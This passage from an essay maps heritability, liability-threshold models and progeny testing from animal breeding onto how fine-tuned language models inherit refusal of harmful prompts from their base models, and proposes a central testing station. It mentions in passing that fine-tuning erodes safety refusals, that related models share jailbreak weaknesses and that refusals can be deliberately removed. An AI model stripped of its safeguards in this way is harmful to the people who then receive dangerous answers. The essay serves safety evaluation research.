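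The disagreement therefore depends on how large the interactions are and how far someone wants to extrapolate. There is little evidence about these interactions in models, and the apparent interaction for the endowment effect in Itzhak and colleagues' experiment may have been noise. Sesardić's reply is convincing for a developer choosing among training recipes already in common use, but it does not help with new kinds of training, which appear often.

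Visscher, Hill and Wray defended the concept in a 2008 review, *Heritability in the Genomics Era*, largely by conceding what it does not mean. They reject the idea that heritability is the proportion of a trait that parents pass on, because parents pass on genes, not traits. They also observe that estimates for similar traits are often similar across populations, as the Dutch and American figures for milk yield are. *Assumption-Free Estimation of Heritability from Genome-Wide Identity-by-Descent Sharing between Full Siblings* (Visscher, Medland and colleagues, 2006) explains that heritability is still useful because both the response to selection and the resemblance between relatives depend on it. Lewontin accepted predicting the response to selection as a legitimate use, but thought it of little importance for people. It matters a great deal to breeders, and perhaps to developers choosing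 a base model.

Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, argues that Lewontin's farm examples blur the difference between an effect, such as a variety doing badly at one location, and the measurable factor that causes it, such as the soil. Similarly, a norm of reaction for models could show that base M loses its refusals under heavy fine-tuning without identifying what in the data or the weights causes the loss.

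### A counterfactual definition

Lei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Heritability*, try to give the concept the causal meaning that Lewontin said it lacked. They imagine an individual with genotype G and a "non-identical twin" with another genotype G′, drawn independently from the same population, that lives through exactly the same environment. If Y(G) and Y(G′) are the trait values of the two, counterfactual heritability is

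ξ = Var(Y(G) − Y(G′)) / (2 Var(Y(G)))

ξ is 0 if changing the genotype never changes the trait and 1 if the environment has no effect. The 2 is there because the difference between two independent values has twice the variance of one. If genes and environment don't interact, ξ equals H². If they do, ξ is usually larger, because swapping the genotype also changes the interaction.

We can't observe the same cow with two genotypes, so in general data can only put bounds on ξ. In the crossed experiment, swapping the base while keeping the dataset changes the base effect (56% of the variance) and the interaction (6%), so ξ is at least 0.62. Everything except the dataset effect (34%) might change with the base, so ξ is at most 0.66. Where ξ falls in that range depends on whether a given seed shifts every base's score in the same way. H² for the same experiment is 0.56, so the gap between the two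 definitions is smaller than the variation we would expect between estimates from different sets of four bases.

These measures can differ much more for yes-or-no traits. In an example from Lei and colleagues, the trait appears when the combined effect of two genes and some environmental noise exceeds a threshold. In that case, h² is 0.14, H² is 0.30 and ξ is 0.85.

This definition makes the causal claim precise, but ξ depends on which genotypes are in the population. Lei and colleagues consider that appropriate for a population concept. ξ also doesn't measure fidelity. If all bases refuse 98% of prompts, swapping one for another doesn't change the refusal rate, however faithfully that trait is passed on.

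### Which question each figure answers

The French geneticist Albert Jacquard argued in 1983 that the word "heritability" covered three concepts: the resemblance of offspring to their parents, the share of variance due to genotype, and the share due to additive effects. These are the first three rows of the following table, and the remaining rows are the other measures relevant to inheritance in models. The last column gives the result for the population in which every base and derivative refuses 98% of harmful prompts.

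| Figure | Question it answers | If every model refuses 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Parent–offspring slope | If two parents differ by a point, how much do their offspring differ on average? | Undefined, or about 0 with noise |
| H² | How much of the variation among these models goes with what they inherited? | Undefined, or 0 with noise |
| h² | How much of it goes with parents' average effects when developers merge them? | Undefined, or 0 with noise |
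| ξ | How much would scores change if each model had another base and the same recipe? | Undefined, or about 0 with noise |
| Mean change | How far does the average move from parents to offspring? | 0 points |
| Share of features kept | How many of the prompts that a parent refuses does its offspring also refuse? | At least 98% |
| Slope after an intervention | If someone changes the parent, how much of the change reaches the offspring? | Unknown until someone changes a parent |
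| Norm of reaction | What does this base score after this recipe? | 98% for every recipe in use |

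## Refusal as a yes-or-no trait with a hidden threshold

Two models that refuse every prompt in a test look identical, even if one was much closer to answering. The test records only yes or no, so it misses differences that might matter after fine-tuning. Geneticists have the same problem with diseases and malformations, which an animal either has or lacks. They assume that the trait depends on an unobserved continuous quantity and appears when that quantity crosses a threshold.

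### From guinea pigs' toes to liability

Guinea pigs usually have three toes on each hind foot, but some strains often grow a fourth. In 1934 the geneticist Sewall Wright found that the frequency of the extra toe varied between branches of one such strain. He concluded, as Fraser (1976) recounts, that the difference between three and four toes "cannot correspond to alternate phases of a single factor", meaning a single gene. He proposed instead that many causes contribute to one underlying character, and that the fourth toe appears when this character passes a threshold.

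Falconer (1966) applied the idea to human disease in *The inheritance of liability to certain diseases* and called the hidden quantity *liability*. It covers everything that makes a person more or less likely to fall ill, including outside circumstances such as exposure to infection. Falconer scales it to follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. If 5% of people have a disease, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above the average liability.

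This makes it possible to estimate heritability from two percentages. In Falconer's example of kidney stones, 0.41% of the relatives of healthy people had the disease, against 2.5% of the relatives of patients. The threshold is 2.646 standard deviations above the mean of the first group and 1.959 above that of the second, so the mean liability of the patients' relatives is 0.687 standard deviations higher. The patients' mean is 2.960 above the general mean. The regression slope of relatives on patients is 0.687 / 2.960, or about 0.23. Parents, siblings and children share half their genes with the patient, so Falconer doubles the slope and gets a heritability of 46%.

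The model also explains a pattern in pyloric stenosis, a narrowing of the stomach's outlet in infants. The disease affects about 0.5% of boys and 0.1% of girls, but in the data Falconer used, 17% of the male relatives of affected girls had it, compared with 5% of the male relatives of affected boys. If girls have a lower average liability, an affected girl must be further above the average for her sex, and her relatives inherit more of whatever caused the disease. Heritability estimates for the four combinations of patient's and relative's sex ranged from 64% to 97%, which Falconer considered reasonably consistent given standard errors of 8 to 13 points.

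Models should show a similar pattern. If a model answers a harmful prompt that 99% of models refuse, its relatives should be more permissive than those of a model that answers a prompt only half refuse. Researchers could test this with a model lineage and a varied set of prompts.

### Converting heritability between the two scales

A researcher can also score the trait as 0 or 1 and estimate heritability as if it were milk yield. The result is usually much lower than the heritability of liability. Dempster and Lerner (1950), in *Heritability of Threshold Characters*, gave the conversion between the two:

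h²(observed) = h²(liability) × z² / (K(1 − K))

Here K is the share of the population that shows the trait, and z is the height of the bell curve at the threshold. A small shift of δ in liability moves about zδ of the population across the threshold, so an additive variance V_A in liability becomes z²V_A on the 0–1 scale. The total variance of a trait scored 0 or 1 is K(1 − K).

For a liability heritability of 0.6, the conversion gives these figures.

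| Share with the trait, K | z | z² / (K(1 − K)) | Observed h² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.399 | 0.637 | 0.38 |
| 5% | 0.103 | 0.224 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.027 | 0.072 | 0.04 |

The formula is symmetrical, so a trait that 95% of individuals show gives the same result as one that 5% show. Inheritance is equally strong in all three rows, so a low observed heritability for a prompt that nearly every model refuses is weak evidence that models don't inherit their response to it.

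The formula assumes a random sample. Researchers who study rare traits often collect extra cases, which raises the variance of the 0–1 scores. For studies that compare cases with unrelated controls, the usual correction multiplies the right-hand side by P(1 − P) / (K(1 − K)), where P is the share of cases in the sample. If 5% of models answer a certain prompt but half of the models in the sample do, a liability heritability of 0.6 gives an observed value of 0.71 instead of 0.13. Treating that sample as random and setting K to 50% would convert 0.71 into a liability heritability of 1.11, above the maximum possible value of 1.

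The formula can also fail when the sample is random. Van Vleck (1972), in *Estimation of heritability of threshold characters*, tested it on simulated data. It worked well for animals with the same father, but for parents and offspring it greatly overestimated heritability when the trait was rare and the true heritability was high. The cause is the step from δ to zδ, which treats the bell curve as flat near the threshold. Visscher and Wray (2015), in *Concepts and Misconceptions about the Polygenic Additive Model Applied to Disease*, also describe the formula as a linear approximation whose upward bias depends on how closely the relatives are related.

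This is a serious problem for fine-tuned models, because their relationship to their parent is closer to a clone's than a calf's. Suppose the liabilities of parent and clone correlate at 0.6 and 5% of individuals show the trait. Then 31% of the clones of affected individuals also show it. The correlation between parent and clone on the 0–1 scale is 0.27, which the formula converts into 1.22 instead of 0.6. Falconer's method, applied to the 5% and 31%, gives 0.56. For closely related models, Falconer's method or a full statistical model of the threshold is much safer.

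### One answer or a whole test

A single answer to a single prompt is a yes-or-no trait, but a refusal rate already varies by degree, so the conversion formula doesn't apply to it. With K set to 80%, the parents' average in the invented example of five families, the formula would wrongly turn the slope of 0.56 into 1.14. The formula assumes a variance of K(1 − K), which is correct for single answers, but refusal rates vary much less than that.

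A *probit model* works at the level of single answers and still allows conclusions about whole models. Visscher and Wray describe it as almost identical to the threshold model. For one answer by one model to one prompt, the liability to refuse is

L = μ + b + m − d + e

and the model refuses if L is above 0. Here μ is a general average, b is the effect of the lineage, and m is how far this model departs from the rest of its lineage. The prompt's effect d is larger for prompts that models are more inclined to answer. The last term, e, is the luck of the individual answer, and by convention its variance is 1. The probability of refusal is then Φ(μ + b + m − d), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

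Suppose a tester fits this model and finds variances of 0.6 for lineages, 0.3 for models within lineages and 1.1 for prompts. The share of variance due to lineage then depends on what the tester wants to describe.

| Trait | Variance in liability | Lineage's share |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per model, all to the same prompt | 0.6 + 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.9 | 32% |
| One answer per model, each to a different random prompt | 0.6 + 0.3 + 1.1 + 1.0 = 3.0 | 20% |
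| A model's general tendency, from a very long test | 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 | 67% |

The conversion formula applies to the first two rows, where each model contributes a single yes or no. If 95% of models refuse the prompt in the first row, lineage's share of the variance on the 0–1 scale is about 0.32 × 0.224, or 7%. The third row is closest to what most people mean by the heritability of refusal, and it needs no conversion because the probit model estimates it directly.

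Fitting the probit model to the raw answers gives a finite liability estimate even for a model that refuses everything, because the fit also uses its relatives' answers and the difficulty of the prompts. Converting each model's refusal rate to a liability with the inverse normal distribution function and then running an ordinary regression fails for such a model, because a 100% refusal rate corresponds to an infinite liability. A more complete probit model would include an interaction between lineage and prompt, since derivatives of one base tend to fail on the same jailbreaks. Without it, the analysis treats a weakness that siblings share as several independent failures.

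### Equal shifts that look unequal

On the liability scale, a recipe shifts the whole curve. The next table shows how a drop of one standard deviation in liability affects models with different starting points. This standard deviation covers the liability of all a model's answers, including differences between prompts.

| Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Points lost | Failures multiplied by |
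|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 34 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 74% | 21 | 5.2 |
| 99.9% | 98.2% | 1.7 | 18 |

The model in the last row looks robust when compared by points lost but the most fragile when compared by failures. Falconer shows the same effect in families. With a heritability of 50%, a disease that affects 0.1% of the population is ten times as common among patients' close relatives. A disease that affects 1% of the population is five times as common among them, and one that affects 10% is only twice as common.

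The refusal rate is still the more useful measure for some purposes. A company that receives a million harmful requests a day should care that the first model in the table now answers 840,000 of them and the last only 18,000. But liability is the better scale for asking whether a recipe acts differently on different base models, because a recipe that lowers every base's liability equally will produce an apparent interaction in the refusal rates if the bases started at different points.

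As Visscher and Wray point out, a trait can be purely additive in liability and strongly non-additive in its outward form, which makes it look epistatic. Suppose two weight changes each raise a model's liability by 0.58 standard deviations, from a starting refusal rate of 2%. Either one alone raises the rate to 7%, so adding the separate gains would predict 12% for both, but together they raise it to 18.6%.

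The dominance of refusal in Choudhary and colleagues' merge did not come from the scale. The jailbreak refusal rates correspond to liabilities of −2.41 and 1.17 for the parents and 0.88 for the merged model. The midpoint between the parents is −0.62, equivalent to a refusal rate of 27%. The ratio of d to a is 0.84 on both the liability scale and the original one.

Liability is hard to measure for the strictest models. A model that refuses 99.9% of prompts has a 61% chance of refusing every prompt in a 500-prompt test, so it would often get the same score as a model that answers a tenth as many prompts. If its liability fell by one standard deviation, it would answer about nine of the 500.

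### Do the assumptions hold for models?

Falconer argues that the bell curve is only a choice of scale, since one can stretch or compress any continuous quantity until it follows that shape. This is true within one population, but comparing two groups, such as parents and offspring, also requires assuming that liability has the same variance in both. Fine-tuning could easily change the variance. If a recipe left the mean liability alone but doubled the standard deviation, refusal of a typical harmful prompt would fall from 95% to 79%, and a tester who assumed equal variances would conclude that the mean had dropped by 0.82 standard deviations.

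When a disease became more common, Falconer could not tell whether the mean or the variance had changed, but someone testing models can tell by using prompts of different difficulty. For a prompt that only 20% of the parents refuse, doubling the standard deviation raises the refusal rate to 34%, while lowering the mean by 0.82 standard deviations cuts it to 5%.

The assumed shape of the curve matters most at the extremes. Gianola (1979), in *Heritability of Polychotomous Characters*, derived conversion formulas for an exponential distribution as well as a normal one. Visscher and Wray note that a logistic curve, which epidemiologists often prefer, leads to nearly the same conclusions about disease genes. For refusal, the difference between the normal and logistic curves depends on the refusal rate. If the hidden trait falls by one standard deviation, a refusal rate of 95% drops to 74% on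 the normal curve and 76% on the logistic one. A rate of 99.9% drops to 98.2% on the normal curve but only to 99.4% on the logistic one, so the normal curve predicts three times as many failures. Predictions for very strict models therefore depend on an assumption that few tests are long enough to check.

Falconer's method also fails when a single gene has a large effect, because liability then falls into separate clumps. Deliberately removing refusals from a model is the equivalent of such a gene. A collection that mixes ordinary derivatives with a few of these models has two clumps, and a single bell curve doesn't describe either one. Plotting the estimated model effects should show the clumps, and it would be sensible to analyse the two groups separately.

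A single threshold is another simplification, because models sometimes answer part of a request or give general information with a warning. A tester using a yes-or-no score has to count each of these replies as either a refusal or an answer. Gianola's formulas allow more than two categories, so a tester could instead place refusals, safe answers and harmful answers in order on one scale with two thresholds.

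The assumption of a single underlying quantity seems least likely to hold. Chang and colleagues' results for 12 models count against it, since the base model accounted for most of the variance in answers to harmless prompts and apparently none in answers to jailbreaks. If one liability governed both, base models that differed on harmless prompts should also have differed on jailbreaks.

### Refusing and answering safely

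Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, compared two ways of evaluating the same answers. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion weights on a general instruction dataset and gave them harmful prompts from four benchmarks. One program checked whether each answer complied with the request, and another, Llama Guard, checked whether it was harmful.

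The models generally complied more often than they gave harmful answers, because many of their safe answers weren't refusals. The two measures agreed better in the larger models. In the smallest Llama they often moved in opposite directions, and over five passes through the training data the model complied more often while its answers became less harmful. A tester who measured only refusals would have concluded that fine-tuning was making this model less safe.

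If a single liability has two thresholds, shifting only its mean can't produce this pattern, because a lower liability to refuse would increase both compliance and harm. Changing the spread as well could produce it. But some mean and spread will fit any pair of rates, so the fit would not be evidence for a single scale. Testing for a single scale would take several prompts of different difficulty, as with the variances.

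Some of the disagreement may come from errors by the judging programs. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suspect that smaller models give less coherent answers, which are harder to judge. They found clear cases of this in a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. After fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, it replied to many harmful prompts with a single letter, and Llama Guard labeled many of these replies unsafe. A single letter is neither a refusal nor useful help with a crime, so the score in such cases reflects that the model has become less able to converse.

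The results also depend on the prompts. An 8-billion-weight Llama fine-tuned on school mathematics gave fewer harmful answers than the original model on one benchmark and more on another. Two pedigree studies, each using one of these benchmarks, would therefore find opposite changes from parent to offspring.

Falconer's work on the two sexes suggests a way to measure the overlap between refusal and safety. He proposed comparing relatives of opposite sexes to find out whether the same genes affect liability in men and women. The resulting estimate equals h_m × h_f × r_G, where h_m and h_f are the square roots of the heritabilities in men and women, and r_G is the *genetic correlation*, which is 1 if the inherited effects in the two sexes are perfectly correlated.

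For models, a tester would regress the offspring's liability to answer safely on the parent's liability to refuse, both in standard deviation units. Suppose the heritability is 0.64 for refusal and 0.49 for safe answering, and the slope is 0.28. If fine-tuning fully preserves the parents' differences, the genetic correlation is 0.28 / (0.8 × 0.7), or 0.5. A base model chosen for strict refusals would then pass on some advantage in safety, but much less than one chosen directly for safe answers.

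## Judging a base model by its fine-tuned descendants

A bull carries genes for milk yield but gives no milk, so dairy breeders judge him by his daughters' milk, a method called the *progeny test*. Refusal is similarly hard to measure in a base model, which has been pretrained but not fine-tuned. The model has learned only to continue text, so it may follow a harmful request with an answer or a list of similar requests, and it seldom declines as a chat assistant would. Some base models occasionally refuse, probably because their training text included chatbot transcripts, but these refusals are weak evidence of how firmly a fine-tuned descendant will refuse.

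Many developers release a chat version of their base model, and a tester could score that instead. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that refusal rates vary widely among these official versions. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, for example, complied with about 70% of the harmful requests in one benchmark. The developers don't disclose their safety data or procedure, so a low score could come from a weak base model or from weak safety training. The paper's main analysis therefore starts from base models, which the researchers could fine-tune under controlled conditions.

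A progeny test is less necessary for benchmark scores, because a base model can already answer many benchmark questions, just as a breeder can weigh a bull directly.

### How many derivatives a verdict needs

The *accuracy* of a progeny test is the correlation between a parent's true breeding value and the estimate from its offspring. Each daughter gets half of the bull's breeding value, so the covariance between that value and his daughters' average is ½V_A. If every daughter has a different mother and they share no environment, their records correlate at h²/4, and the average of n records has a variance of V_P(1 + (n − 1)h²/4)/n. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

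accuracy = √(nh² / (4 + (n − 1)h²))

This is a special case of a general formula in Dekkers, in *Deterministic Models for EBV*, which covers any kind of relative. A fine-tuned model inherits much as a clone does, so the relationship is 1 instead of ½. The formula becomes

accuracy = √(nt / (1 + (n − 1)t))

where t is the share of the variance among derivatives that lies between base models.

| Number of offspring | Bull's daughters, h² = 0.5 | Derivatives, t = 0.5 | Derivatives, t = 0.2 |
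|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

A developer can thus learn more about a base model from four derivatives than a farmer can learn about a bull from ten daughters. Estimating traits with low heritability takes many more offspring. In an example from Groen Kennisnet's *Effects of number of offspring on the accuracy*, a bull needs 10 daughters for an accuracy of 0.85 when h² is 0.8 and 48 when it is 0.2.

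Accuracy also determines how much of an observed advantage to expect in future descendants. In an example from Dekkers with h² = 0.3, a bull's four daughters give on average 125 kg more milk than their herdmates. The accuracy is only 0.49, so his future daughters should be about 31 kg above average. For base models, the expected advantage is the observed one multiplied by the square of the accuracy. If t is 0.5 and four derivatives refuse 10 points more than average, the next should refuse about 8 points more than average.

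More offspring don't help much if they share an environment. Lush (1944) gave an early version of the formula and noted that half-sisters' records in pooled dairy data correlated at 0.2 to 0.3, largely because herds differed. He estimated that one daughter's record correlated with her father's breeding value at about 0.2 to 0.3. If both correlations are 0.25, accuracy cannot exceed 0.5, however many daughters the bull has. For models, if t is 0.5 and each base's derivatives share a recipe that adds 0.2 to their correlation, accuracy levels off at 0.85.

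### From mothers and daughters to herdmates

American breeders took decades to deal with this problem, as Weigel et al. (2017) recount. From about 1915, local bull associations compared each daughter's milk with her mother's. The United States Department of Agriculture took over the calculation and mailed the results to bull owners for four decades. Mother and daughter usually lived on the same farm, so the comparison removed some of the differences between herds, but not changes in feed or weather between generations. Chance variation in the mother's yield added a large error. Nobody shrank the estimates towards the average, so bulls with only a few daughters tended to get the most extreme ratings.

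Artificial insemination, available from the late 1930s, let one bull have hundreds of daughters in many herds. In 1954 researchers in Britain and the United States published a better method, which compared each daughter with her *contemporaries*, the other cows milked in the same herd at the same time. The department adopted it in 1961 and also shrank each bull's estimate according to his number of daughters. A 1974 refinement accounted for the quality of the contemporaries' own fathers, and while it was in use the cows' genetic merit rose by about 45 kg of milk per lactation each year.

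Publicly uploaded derivatives resemble the records of the early bull associations, because developers choose their own bases and recipes. The counterpart of a contemporary group would be a set of derivatives that one developer made from different bases with the same recipe, at about the same time, and that a tester scored on the same prompts. Dairy statisticians must compromise when defining these groups, because a narrow group matches conditions closely but may contain too few animals for a reliable average.

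### Best linear unbiased prediction

Charles Henderson, a statistician at Cornell University, combined grouping and shrinkage in one calculation called *best linear unbiased prediction* (BLUP). Computers were too slow for it until 1972, when Cornell first used it to rank bulls. The model is

y = Xb + Zu + e

Here y lists the scores, b holds the effects of known conditions such as the contemporary group, u holds the parents' breeding values, and e is the remainder. X and Z are tables that record which conditions and which parent go with each score. BLUP treats the breeding values as draws from a distribution with a known variance, which pulls the estimates for parents with few offspring towards the average. "Best" means that its prediction errors have the smallest variance of any linear unbiased method.

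In this invented example, two developers fine-tune three bases. Refusal rates are average percentages, with the number of derivatives in brackets. The variance among bases equals the variance among one developer's derivatives of the same base, so t is 0.5 within each developer's models.

| Base | Strict developer | Lenient developer | Plain average | Lead over B within developer | BLUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
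| A | 90 (4) | none | 90 | +6 | +1.9 |
| B | 84 (4) | 64 (4) | 74 | 0 | −3.2 |
| C | none | 70 (1) | 70 | +6 | +1.3 |

The plain average puts C last because only the lenient developer used it. A and C each beat B by 6 points when the models come from the same developer. BLUP gives each base's distance from an average base, and it places A slightly ahead of C because C has only one derivative. The comparison depends on B, the only base both developers used, because without it no calculation could separate the effects of the bases from those of the developers.

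BLUP can also use data from relatives. Since 1989 the American dairy system has included all known family relationships, so each cow's record affects the estimates for her relatives. In the same way, the estimate for a new base model with few derivatives could use data from an earlier version by the same maker. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) found in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* that lineage helps to predict benchmark scores for 2,934 public models.

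Some problems remain after grouping. Weigel et al. describe farmers who bred their best cows to the most expensive bulls, which made those bulls look better than they were, even in comparisons within one herd. A developer who saves the best dataset for the strongest base inflates that base's estimate in the same way. The dairy system can correct for this because it also estimates the cows' breeding values. For models, the dataset would have to be a separate condition in b, which requires developers to disclose it and use it on more than one base.

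### The derivatives that nobody uploads

Selective publication is harder to correct because nobody knows how many derivatives are missing. Suppose developers upload only derivatives that refuse at least 80% of harmful prompts. Across all derivatives, published or not, one base's average 85% and another's 75%, both with a standard deviation of 6 points. Developers then publish about 80% of the better base's derivatives and 20% of the other's. The published derivatives average about 87% and 83%, so a 10-point difference shrinks to 4.

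Dairy records have a similar gap, because farmers sell or slaughter poor milkers early. The department extended those cows' partial records to a full 305 days and delayed each bull's rating until the short records could no longer distort it. Public repositories seldom contain partial records of abandoned fine-tunes. Weigel et al. note that statistical models covering several traits reduce selection bias if the data behind the selection decisions are available. For AI models, those data would be the developers' unpublished test scores.

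Bulls can also be missing from the data. American breeders have had official predictions from DNA since 2009, as *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* describes, so they no longer need to wait years for a bull's daughters. According to *Association of pedigree indexes and genomic breeding values*, young bulls chosen from DNA tests made up 48% of those used for artificial insemination after three years and 73% after ten. Bulls with very poor predictions probably never have daughters, according to Hoard's Dairyman's *How reliable are genomic evaluations*, so the data leave out the low end of the range. Among the top 10% of bulls in 2014, predictions of overall economic merit had a reliability of only 6% when checked against later results, and among the top 100 it was zero. Changes in the merit formula explain some of this, but a narrow range of candidates also lowers a predictor's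 measured reliability.

### Spread as a trait

Two base models can have derivatives with the same average refusal rate, but one model's derivatives can be more predictable than the other's. This comparison is hypothetical and assumes that refusal rates follow a bell curve.

| | Steady base | Erratic base |
|---|---|---|
| Mean refusal rate | 85% | 85% |
| Standard deviation | 2 points | 6 points |
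| Expected best of ten derivatives | 88% | 94% |
| Expected worst of ten | 82% | 76% |
| Derivatives that refuse less than 75% | fewer than one in a million | about 5% |

If developers upload only the best of ten fine-tuning attempts, the base model with erratic results appears 6 points better than the one with steady results. A company that fine-tunes once and deploys the result should still prefer the steadier model.

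Animal breeders want uniform offspring as well, and they have asked whether uniformity is heritable. Hill and Mulder, in *Genetic analysis of environmental variation*, write an animal's trait value as

P = μ + A_m + x√(σ²_E + A_v)

A_m is the genetic effect on the average, A_v is the genetic effect on the environmental variance, σ²_E is the population mean of that variance, and x is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. Across the collected estimates, mostly for body weight and litter size, the median heritability of the variance was about 3%. But the standard deviation of A_v was typically about 30% of σ²_E, so some families vary much more than others.

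These figures are compatible because one animal's record reveals very little about its variance. *Genetic heterogeneity of within-family variance of body weight in Atlantic salmon* explains that deviations from the expected weight centre on zero whatever the variance. *Genetic heterogeneity of residual variance for growth traits in American angus Cattle* found the same combination in birth weight, where the variance had a heritability of at most 1% and a standard deviation equal to 38 to 62% of its mean.

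A tester therefore needs many more derivatives to judge a base's spread than to judge its average. For a variance with a heritability of 5%, Hill and Mulder give an accuracy of 0.22 from one clone, 0.59 from ten and 0.92 from a hundred. When t is 0.5, four derivatives estimate the mean about as accurately as a hundred clones estimate that variance. In the invented comparison, the variances differ by a factor of nine. With five derivatives of each base, the observed ratio must reach 9.6 to be significant on the usual test, so the test would miss this difference about half the time. With ten of each, a ratio of 4 is enough.

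Attempts to breed for uniformity have had mixed results. One experiment selected pigs for high or low variability in the acidity of their meat and found no response to selection, but it estimated each breeding value from only four offspring. In rabbits, selection changed the variability of birth weight and of litter size substantially in the first generation and much less afterwards. Hill and Mulder suspect some publication bias in this literature.

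The measurement scale can also create differences in spread. When researchers transformed data on litter size in pigs and rabbits to make the distributions more symmetrical, the heritability of the variance fell by about half, and its genetic correlation with the mean changed sign. Refusal rates have a similar problem because the percentage scale compresses differences near 100%. If derivatives vary by 0.3 standard deviations in liability on either side of their average, their refusal rates range from 71 to 87% for a base whose derivatives typically refuse 80% of prompts, but only from 96 to 99% for one whose derivatives typically refuse 98%. Comparing spreads on the liability scale avoids this problem. Whether base models really differ in spread is an open question, though in Chang and colleagues' experiment with 12 models, derivatives that differed only in their seed varied much more for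 one base than for another.

### Studies that gave many bases the same training

Chang and colleagues came closest to running a large progeny test. They gave 75 small base models the same safety training, with two seeds each. They estimated that the base accounted for 81% of the variance. If so, two derivatives per base give an accuracy of 0.95, but only for that training recipe.

Most other recent work uses fewer bases or fewer derivatives. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) uses one refusal recipe for every model, with 80 harmful requests paired with short refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with normal answers. Every model received the same settings and seed, so each has a single derivative. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trains three model families in two stages, one for declining harmful requests and one for declining questions the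 model can't answer. Doing safety training first gave high refusal rates but badly damaged general ability. The reverse order did not cause this damage, and the researchers adopted it for all three families. A progeny test would require making such a choice before seeing the results, or making it on bases outside the comparison.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports identical training settings for three models, except that the smallest, a Qwen with 1.5 billion weights, trained for three passes through the data and the others for four. Those numbers may suit each model, but they make it hard to separate the effect of the base from the effect of the number of passes.

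*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* is a small but full progeny test, with two parents, two datasets and five seeds. The paper calls the parents instruction-tuned but links to pages whose names lack the usual "Instruct" label, so it isn't clear whether they were raw models. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. This raised harmfulness far less than fine-tuning on the human-written answers did, so the content or format of the data mattered more than the process of fine-tuning.

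### A test station for base models

In 1969, when Japan had no national milk recording on farms, it began progeny testing 180 young bulls by keeping their daughters at government stations, according to *Development of genetic evaluation for milk production traits of Holsteins in Japan*. The stations removed most differences between herds but were expensive, which limited the number of bulls. Central testing of base models would be much cheaper, since fine-tuning on a few hundred or a few thousand examples takes hours, while a daughter takes years to grow up and give milk.

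The station would fix the traits and prompts before any training. It should score both refusal and safe answering, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the two can diverge. It would then apply the same fine-tuning recipes to every base model, with an equal budget for tuning the settings. A reasonable set of recipes might include training on a small refusal dataset, an ordinary instruction dataset, a narrow task such as school mathematics, and each base model's own answers as a control.

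The invented crossed experiment in the discussion of environment shows how to divide the runs. Its variance components were 56 for bases, 34 for datasets, 6 for their interaction and 4 for error. This table gives the accuracy of various designs for estimating a base's average over all datasets of that kind.

| Derivatives of each base | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 3, each on a different random dataset | 0.89 |
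| 1, on one dataset common to all bases | 0.92 |
| 10 seeds on one common dataset | 0.95 |
| 3, one on each of three common datasets | 0.97 |
| 20, with five seeds on each of four common datasets | 0.99 |

Three derivatives on three common datasets give a more accurate estimate than ten on one, because extra seeds can't average out the interaction between base model and dataset. Estimating the spread does require extra seeds. If the spread is similar for every recipe, the design with 20 derivatives puts the true standard deviation between about 0.7 and 1.5 times the estimate. Using that design for ten bases would take 200 fine-tuning runs.

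For each base, the station should publish the mean under every recipe, the spread between seeds and the spread between recipes. The spread between seeds limits how well a single run can be predicted, while the spread between recipes shows how much the developer's choice of data matters. Running the prompts twice on each derivative would let the station subtract the test's own noise, which would otherwise make every base look more variable than it is.

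The station should also report the worst result, but its expected value depends on the number of attempts. If results follow a bell curve, the worst of ten derivatives lies about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean on average, and the worst of fifty about 2.2 below, so every base model needs the same number of runs. Runs that fail or produce incoherent models should count too. A refusal rate counts all compliant answers equally, so the station should also look at how harmful the answers are. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, a fine-tuned Mistral model's answers to requests for hate speech had a mean toxicity of around 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, but some scored far higher.

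## What has been measured for refusal, values, calibration and benchmark scores

No such test station seems to exist yet, and no one appears to have published an estimate of h² for refusal, values, calibration or any other trait of a language model. *Heritability in Morphological Robot Evolution* (2021) does estimate h² for robots whose designs evolve over generations, by regressing the offspring's average trait value on the parents'. The evidence for language models comes from studies run for other purposes, such as checking whether fine-tuning makes a model less safe. Most of these studies report only one or two of the quantities a breeder would want.

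### Refusal before and after fine-tuning

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, the small progeny test described earlier, has the tidiest design. Its researchers fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on two instruction datasets of 14,624 examples each, with no questions about safety, and saved a copy of each derivative after each of five passes through the data. Including the control models trained on Llama's own answers, this gave 150 models. The researchers counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled.

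The share of requests fulfilled rose in all four pairings of parent and dataset, and further training never brought it back down. Among identically tuned Llamas, the share ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, a difference of about 40 requests. Part of that spread is test noise, because the models chose their words partly at random. Across five tests of the same model, the results generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for their parents. One fine-tuned Llama, asked for an insult aimed at Asian students, scolded the user in one run and wrote xenophobic abuse in another.

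The study therefore estimates the mean change from parent to offspring and the error variance. It can't estimate a parent–offspring slope, because a line always fits two parents exactly. The same researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and its harmfulness fell. They suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during fine-tuning or when the model answers. If so, the person who made that derivative doesn't know its full recipe.

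Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared derivatives that other people had uploaded to Hugging Face with the parent chat models, a Llama with 1 billion weights and a Qwen with 1.7 billion. They used 15 benchmarks and had three judging programs vote on each answer. The table gives the average number of points that derivatives lost on a 0–100 scale, so a negative number is an improvement.

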